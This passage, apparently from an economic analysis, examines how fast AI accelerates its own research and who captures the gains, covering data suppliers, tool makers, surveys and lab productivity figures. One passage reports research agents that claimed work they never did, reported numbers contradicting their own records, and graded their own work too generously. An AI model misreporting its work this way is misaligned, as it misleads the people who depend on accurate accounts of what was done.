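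Farboodi and colleagues find that if the economy also invests part of its output in more machines, growth becomes explosive even with steeply diminishing returns, because more machines generate more records. The result depends on the generous assumptions that data never goes out of date and that productivity can rise without limit.

Automation also spreads unevenly. If one task can easily replace another, machines concentrate on tasks with plenty of data, which then gain more data, and people may keep the rest. At η = 0.5, this can happen when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 2. Below that, the economy needs some of every task, so machines eventually take over nearly all of them. The same happens when data from one task is useful for others. If the number of machines doesn't grow, however, automating the last tasks takes a very long time. For example, if the share of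 tasks left to people fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10% after five years, it would not reach 1% until year 50.

If machines cannot do a task at all, they leave no records, so the loop cannot start. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem and suggest that developers solve it by hiring experts. In one version of their model, machines need a minimum amount of data before they can produce anything, and at η = 0.5, doubling a task's start-up hurdle quadruples that minimum.

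The firms that recruit these experts will have work as long as developers keep moving on to harder tasks. But once AI can do a task, the records come from use of the AI, and they go to whoever runs the product.

### What an expert-labelling firm keeps

Mercor, one of these recruiters, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The figures come from financial documents reported by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so over the half-year about $410 million went to lawyers, doctors, writers and other experts, and Mercor kept about $200 million.

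Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Its running costs come out of that margin, including AI inference. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Some of the money that model developers pay Mercor therefore probably returns to them or to their cloud companies.

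Mercor's fees are a small part of a developer's costs, which normally makes it easier for a supplier to raise prices. But developers can also buy from Surge AI, Scale AI or Handshake AI, and specialists can work for more than one of these companies. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI at about $1 billion each in 2025. If expertise is the scarce input, much of the scarcity rent should go to the experts. Mercor's accounts are consistent with this, but they do not show how much the experts would have earned elsewhere.

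Mercor told investors that its gross margin would reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. That will be hard if it mainly sells people's time, because each new order requires more paid hours. But once it has built a training environment, it can sell it to several developers, unless the first buyer insists on exclusive use. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for AI agents. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune some months earlier.

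About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers, so losing one of them could seriously damage the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that it has already lost Meta's business after a security breach. Mercor plans to cut the developers' share to less than a third by 2030 by selling testing and training services to start-ups and large companies. It is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

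Investors seem to believe in the plan. In November they invested $750 million in Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). That valuation is about ten times the annualised revenue Mercor reported in June, and about 30 times the gross profit that revenue would yield at the second-quarter margin. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each of the three founders owns about 21%. On paper, each founder's stake is worth about ten times what all the contractors together earned in the first half of the year.

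### What owners of existing content earn

A publisher or website that licenses text it already has incurs almost no extra costs, so it keeps nearly all of the fee, apart from whatever it owes its authors. The fees have been small by the standards of AI spending. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit told investors its data licences were worth $203 million in total over two to three years.

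The best-known payment to authors is the $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company spent roughly that much on compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for books it could buy.

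General text also has many substitutes. A developer that cannot agree on a price with one newspaper can train on others, and a licence gives it no advantage over rivals that can buy the same one. An archive is worth more if it contains something that appears nowhere else, or if a product needs to quote today's news.

### What tool makers earn

Cursor, Lovable and other makers of coding tools pay a model developer for every request their customers make. If a customer pays $40 a month and makes requests that cost the tool maker $30, the tool maker keeps $10 to cover everything else. The model developer may also sell its own coding agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. If serving the same customer costs the developer $15, it can charge $35 and still make a profit. The tool maker would have to give up half its margin to match that price.

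A tool maker can protect its profits by sending easy requests to a cheaper model. Only the tool maker can also see which suggestions programmers accept, reject or rewrite. With enough of these records, it can train its own model for the most common requests and pay the model developer less.

Data platforms are less exposed. Databricks, which stores and processes other companies' data, reported annualised revenue of $5.4 billion in February 2026. It sells to thousands of businesses that, like cloud customers, would find it costly to move their data.

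Larger firms buy many smaller tool makers, or hire their staff and license their technology. In 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose software tracks training experiments. In May 2026 Google agreed to pay about $100 million to hire more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI and license its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). A few months later Google was discussing a similar deal with Mechanize. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* put the price at more than $1.5 billion for some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence, or about $43 million per Mechanize employee.

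Mechanize had raised money at a $500 million valuation earlier in the year, so the deal would at least triple the value of its owners' shares. Because the licence would not be exclusive, Google would be paying largely for people who know how to build environments. That knowledge is scarce now, but other engineers can learn it.

### Why NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 data sets. Estrada (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that the company's annualised revenue is only about $150 million, or roughly $8 per user. NVIDIA is paying about 86 times revenue for a company that says it is close to making a profit.

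Hugging Face's owners would earn far more from selling the company than from running it. Investors valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023, according to The Next Web (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, with up to $1 billion more in shares to retain employees.

The price makes more sense for a chip supplier than for an investor who wants Hugging Face's own profits. Fortune (2026) points out that good open models give customers an alternative to closed developers and keep more of the market on NVIDIA's hardware. Better free models can also raise chip rents while chips are scarce, as in the earlier example of a chip rented by the hour. Hugging Face makes such models easier to find and use, so NVIDIA could gain from it even if the site never earned much. Fortune also suggests that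 NVIDIA may want Hugging Face's users to take up cloud capacity that would otherwise sit idle, because it has guaranteed some of its customers' cloud contracts.

The sum is small for NVIDIA, and Morningstar's *Nvidia* calls the deal immaterial to the company's future results. The deal may matter to NVIDIA's rivals, because Hugging Face also supports their chips, and a small change, such as which chip the site suggests by default, could influence what many developers use. NVIDIA has promised that the site will stay open to all models and hardware and that nobody will have to use NVIDIA chips. The US Justice Department is nevertheless asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

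NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep its promise. Anyone can download an open model and put it on another site, so developers who stopped trusting Hugging Face could leave. Scale AI ran into this problem in 2025. After Meta bought 49% of it, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their orders because they did not want a rival to learn about their training. NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027.

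### Whether AI can replace its own suppliers

AI already helps build training tasks. Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineer* describes staff using coding agents to build tasks, each with a prompt, an environment and an automatic grader. As agents make tasks cheaper to build, model developers can build more of them in-house, and suppliers have to pass on much of the saving to keep developers as customers.

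Models can also write their own training examples. *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) models the trade-off between AI-generated data, which costs much less, and real-world data, which is higher in quality and leads firms to make fewer errors. The errors matter less where a computer can check the answer. For example, a model can write a million programming problems, and the developer can discard every one whose solution fails its tests. If the same model writes the question, supplies the answer and marks the result, with no outside check, a mistake can pass through all three steps.

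Choosing among existing texts may be easier to automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. They would filter the data in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. Progress in data could then speed up along with the rest of AI research. But each trial would need compute, so the data shortage would partly become a chip shortage.

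Coding agents could also rebuild many of the tools, because the software behind an experiment tracker or a model-hosting site is not very hard to copy. Attracting Hugging Face's users to a copy would be harder, because developers publish their models where other developers will look for them.

The data that is hardest to replace takes a long time to arrive. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) measures how long it takes to find out whether an AI system's answer was right. In well-known successes such as Go, protein folding and competition mathematics, this took less than a second, so a million answers could be checked one after another in less than 12 days. If each check took a day, a thousand would take almost three years. Running many trials at once helps, but their results cannot guide the next attempt until they come in. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and more chips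 or a better grader would not shorten that wait.

Private records of how people do their work are also hard to replace. Farboodi and colleagues give a law firm's cases and a hedge fund's investment process as examples. Most owners of such records are companies outside the AI industry. They may prefer to train a model for their own use, since selling the records could help a competitor.

A shortage of this kind of data may not stop the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms, many of them easy to check by computer, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. AI could keep getting faster at improving its own software even if a lack of data held it back in law, medicine or management. Developers would then have better and better research tools but fewer new customers to pay for the next round of chips.

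## The view that the loop is weak and users get most of the gains

Suppliers may receive little of the value AI creates, because users get better AI for less money. On this view, AI speeds up its own development only in bursts, so no developer pulls far ahead, and competition forces developers to pass their gains on to customers. If this is right, the revenue loop is also weak, because lower prices leave developers less to spend on chips.

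### Growth spurts

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes the first ten times cheaper but cannot help with the second. If the total cost was 100, it falls to 55, because the first process now costs 5 and the second still costs 50. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of only about 1.8. It can never more than double, because the second process would still cost 50 even if the first were free.

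Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process that AI helps with raises total efficiency by 0.5%. By the end, that process is only 9% of the cost, so a further 1% improvement adds 0.09%. The research loop runs through total efficiency, so it is now more than five times weaker. Some processes also have limited room to improve. If a program uses a chip at half its theoretical speed, rewriting the program can at most double its speed.

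Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to fields from cancer drugs to software. AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as choosing a new model design. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents handle 79% of checks on training runs and complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, even though this is the kind of work where Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most.

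However, one spurt can follow another. If a later model also makes the second process ten times cheaper, the cost drops from 55 to 10 and the total gain becomes tenfold. The loop fades only if AI keeps failing at something essential to research.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents are robots that pick quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the top, while people can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is:

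λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples and agents can reach only the lowest 60. People halve the number of apples left with every $1 million spent, and agents halve the number of low apples left with every $200,000.

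| Spending | Agents alone find | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 49 | 29 |
| $1 million | 58 | 50 |
| $2 million | 60 | 75 |
| $3 million | 60 | 88 |

The cheapest plan is to spend about $520,000 on agents, which find 50 apples, and then switch to people. At that point the agents still pick low apples five times as fast as people, but only 10 of the 50 remaining apples are low. People would have needed $1 million to find the first 50, so the agents save about $480,000. After the switch, people halve what is left with every $1 million, as they would have without AI, so the agents give progress a one-time boost but don't make it permanently faster.

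Most models of AI research track one number, such as algorithmic efficiency, so they cannot show this effect. Two programs can be equally efficient even if agents have already searched only one of them, and searching that one again would achieve little. Cunningham and Shetty value one search, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

Supporters of this view cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who had an agent speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, a human-invented training method called Muon cut the time by 21%, while two patches from AI systems saved roughly 1% each. This comparison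 slightly favors Muon, which arrived when the record was still 31 minutes. The record has since fallen to 1.4 minutes, which leaves less room for improvement.

In a harder test from October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covers only one technique, but it suggests that some research advances are still beyond AI agents.

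Better AI models will find improvements that current ones can't reach. In a second version of the apple-picking model, the apples a robot eats make the next robot taller, by 0.4 cm each. If one more centimetre of height gets a robot two more apples, the next robot gains only 0.8 cm and growth fades. If it gets three more, the next robot gains 1.2 cm and growth sustains itself. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured. Developers also release models so often that a series of separate jumps may look like smooth progress.

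METR estimates that Anthropic recently made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, mostly thanks to AI, which suggests that easy improvements have not run out. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to check.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

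The research loop can accelerate on narrow capabilities alone, meaning those that help improve algorithms. For the broad ones that most of the economy needs, Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition. They accelerate only if:

strength of the narrow loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2, enough to accelerate by itself, but pass-through shrinks by 0.3% with every 1% gain in efficiency. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, so broad capability keeps improving but at a slowing percentage rate. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress in messier work.

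Researchers at Princeton have tested AI on work that a computer cannot easily grade. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes how Sayash Kapoor's team took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. For each, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write its own paper. The original authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

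The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when a method failed and reviewed its own work too generously. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused. Two papers are a very small sample, however, and some experts think tighter controls around the model would fix some of these problems.

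A larger test gave worse results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine leading agents write 135 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the research directions and set conditions for each paper to meet. No paper met all its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

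The Princeton tasks were AI research, so weakness at open-ended work could slow the research loop as well as the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that narrow gains may also help with other work. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either would help in jobs where data is scarce.

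### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that even AI that could do open-ended work might change the economy slowly. They use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, not as something like a separate species.

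In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether trials can become faster too, and they criticise people who only name the obstacle. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

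In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allowed that recursive self-improvement might cause a sudden break, but he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September he used programming to support this. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing every task that people can specify and people doing the vaguer work in between.

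In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that a company can pay people to record themselves doing any kind of work, then train AI on the recordings. This could eventually cover less clearly defined work too, though it would not shorten a clinical trial. Slow adoption outside AI laboratories also hurts the revenue loop more than the research loop, because a laboratory can use its own new model immediately.

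### What free models do to prices

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Jared Grogan argues that the cost of training no longer protects developers from competition. Although that cost rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to an estimated $500 million for GPT-4.5, most training text is public, and DeepSeek reported training R1 for less than $6 million. DeepSeek also published its methods, such as a design that activates only about a twentieth of the model for each piece of text. Anyone can now download a comparable model and run it on rented chips, so a developer that charges much more than the running cost loses customers. Grogan expects the firms that build products on models to displace the developers.

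Grogan's comparison of DeepSeek's $6 million with forecasts of $5–10 billion for a leading training run leaves out most research spending, because final runs are only a small part of it. It also overlooks that a developer starting from published methods avoids many failed experiments. Shrinking benchmark gains are weaker evidence than he suggests that bigger models are no longer worth the money. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on a general knowledge test, up from about 70% for GPT-3.5, a modest gain in points that meant fewer than half as many errors.

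Investors have not followed his reasoning so far. In March 2026, he described the financing behind developers' valuations as collapsing, a month after investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Salvaggio reports that in November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing.

### What people would want for giving up chatbots

The best direct evidence that users gain comes from a survey in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). They asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share who refused each offer to estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up the tools.

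The average user's consumer surplus from generative AI, the benefit beyond what they pay, was $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. The paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, against about $7 billion in American revenue, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

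An enthusiastic minority of users accounts for much of the total. The median user wanted only $11.40, while 12% refused even $500. If each of them is counted at $500, that 12% makes up about $60 of the $124.50 average. The true surplus could be higher, because some of them would have held out for more than $500. It could also be lower, because nobody actually had to give anything up.

The revenue figure also leaves out sales to businesses, although almost half the respondents use AI at work. Some of the benefit they reported may come from tools their employers pay for. The survey shows that consumers gain far more than they pay, but not how companies and their AI suppliers divide the gains from business use.

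Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which fits the claim that consumers can easily switch. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, and all the growth came from new users.

### Old models and the best one

The price of a given AI ability can fall while developers charge as much as before for their best models. Suppose last year's leading model cost $10 a task and a freely available model can now do the same work for $1. Someone who wants help with a letter saves $9, or 90%. A programmer may still pay $10 a task for the newest model because it finishes jobs that the old one could not.

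Competition among free models also doesn't show how much competition there is among the most advanced ones. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agrees that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff. But he sees two or three laboratories forming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If he is right, people who use AI for everyday questions could keep most of their gains, while companies that need the newest model could pay for much of the research behind the next one.

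## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Developers' own reports for 2026 range from no significant acceleration at Google DeepMind to eight times as much code per engineer at Anthropic. They differ mostly because the companies measure different things. An engineer can write more code without finishing projects sooner, or finish more projects without finding anything that improves the next model. Even useful findings may only keep progress steady if improvements are getting harder to find.

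### What researchers and engineers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI tools helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but reported that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

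The two answers differ because people take on different work once AI makes that work quick to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on one analysis. With AI the analysis takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the analysis, the value of her week has risen by only 20%. METR considers value the better guide to how much people contribute to AI progress.

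Looking back, the median respondent to METR's survey estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025. The median estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own productivity, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

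Anthropic's figure is higher. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the dashboard, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count such extras. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible. Ryan Greenblatt is more doubtful. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post whose title says he would radically shorten his AI timelines if the fourfold gain were real.

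Anthropic's researchers may actually gain more than METR's respondents, because they had a model that the public could not yet use, but they may also overstate their gains because they work for the company that sells it.

### The trial that found a slowdown

The best reason to distrust such self-reports is an experiment METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating the speedup by about 40 percentage points.

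That result comes from tools that are now well out of date. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

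Both estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

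METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more. METR is now redesigning the experiment. No published trial of this kind covers Mythos Preview or its successors, so the largest claims still depend on surveys and model developers' internal figures.

### Code, experiments and research decisions

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. At Google, the AI-written share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

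These figures are a poor measure of the speed of research. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make her only 1.43 times as productive. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Some of the additional code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have had anyone spend that long on it, so the time saved overstates the value of the fixes.

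Anthropic also tests how well its models run experiments by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3 times on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

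In a less tightly defined project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

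A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic searched real work sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed its models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

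The researchers had gone wrong in all of these cases, so they were easy to beat. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If every research decision belonged to one of these two sets, Mythos Preview would do better overall only if the researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

OpenAI's best-known figure, a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference, measures how much it uses AI in research. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI evidently considers its agents worth a growing number of chips, but the figure does not measure how much research those chips produced.

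### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind tried to measure whether overall progress had sped up. The main finding of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new flagship model, was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

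By September, AI was writing 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, according to Huxiu, but only 11.9% counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. People had to steer, correct or partly rewrite the other 88.1%. In that figure, a change that needed three short instructions counts the same as one an engineer largely rewrote, so it doesn't show how much work people did.

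Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said AI had helped speed up the launches, but did not claim that the loop runs by itself.

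Both accounts can be true. Suppose DeepMind's index rose ten points last year and would have risen only eight this year without AI, because ideas get harder to find. If AI makes research 25% more productive, the index rises ten points again. The safety report would then be right to find no acceleration, even though Kavukcuoglu could correctly credit AI with a fifth of the year's progress.

The two accounts also cover different periods and different kinds of progress. The code figures end in September, before any of the four models came out. Three of those models followed Argon and offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. A lab that gets faster at adapting one design into several products will launch more often, even if its best model improves no faster. Google also had reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview about its new products.

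Anthropic's account is closer to Kavukcuoglu's. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei wrote that progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. On 30 November he proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model in research on the next one. The delay would achieve little unless the new model could speed up that research considerably.

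Some outside evidence supports a faster pace. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, its Opus 3 model could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Developers were also adding compute over this period, so the trend does not show how much of the acceleration came from AI's own research. METR's estimate that Anthropic made two years of progress in one, mostly because of AI, is more direct evidence, but it covers only one company.

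### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to check whether the research loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They rearrange the condition for the research loop as:

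return to research × gain in research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experimental compute and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The last term is about 6.5. Across many models, a 1% increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 0.065 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in efficiency has the same effect. On that assumption, tripling efficiency would add about seven points.

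With these values, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds one ECI point. The loop can sustain itself only if that point makes research about another 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Anthropic would have reached this threshold if adopting Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.7 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's poll suggests, the gain per point was:

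ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

The calculation uses a logarithm because the gains compound. At the threshold rate, 16 points would have multiplied productivity by e^(16/6.5), or about 12. Even if Anthropic's staff estimated their fourfold gain correctly, it was well short of the gain the loop would have needed.

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. The table shows how this changes with other inputs.

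| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Threshold per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

The gain per point is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" for it. The poll was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines figures for two models. It also averages over more than a year. If most of the gain came recently, as Cunningham and colleagues think likely, the loop is stronger now than the average suggests.

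The labour correction, by contrast, lowers the estimated speedup. The poll was about how much more people produced, but research also needs compute for experiments, and AI does not multiply that compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a third of the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6.

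The return to research is also uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for pre-training small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If research effort still triples every year, the return is about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. But if AI contributed to the tenfold growth, research effort must also have more than tripled each year, and the return would be lower than 2.1.

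Combining the two favourable assumptions with the labour correction gives a strength of 0.79, still below the threshold of 1 at which progress would accelerate by itself. This figure excludes the revenue loop, which would add to it. To reach the threshold, the revenue loop would have to contribute 0.21 in this favourable case, or 0.81 with the labour correction alone.

The figure of 6.5 ECI points may also be too high. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms can fully replace extra training compute, but there is evidence that they have helped large models more than small ones. If so, better algorithms would add fewer points on a fixed stock of chips. At 4 points, the threshold would rise to 25%.

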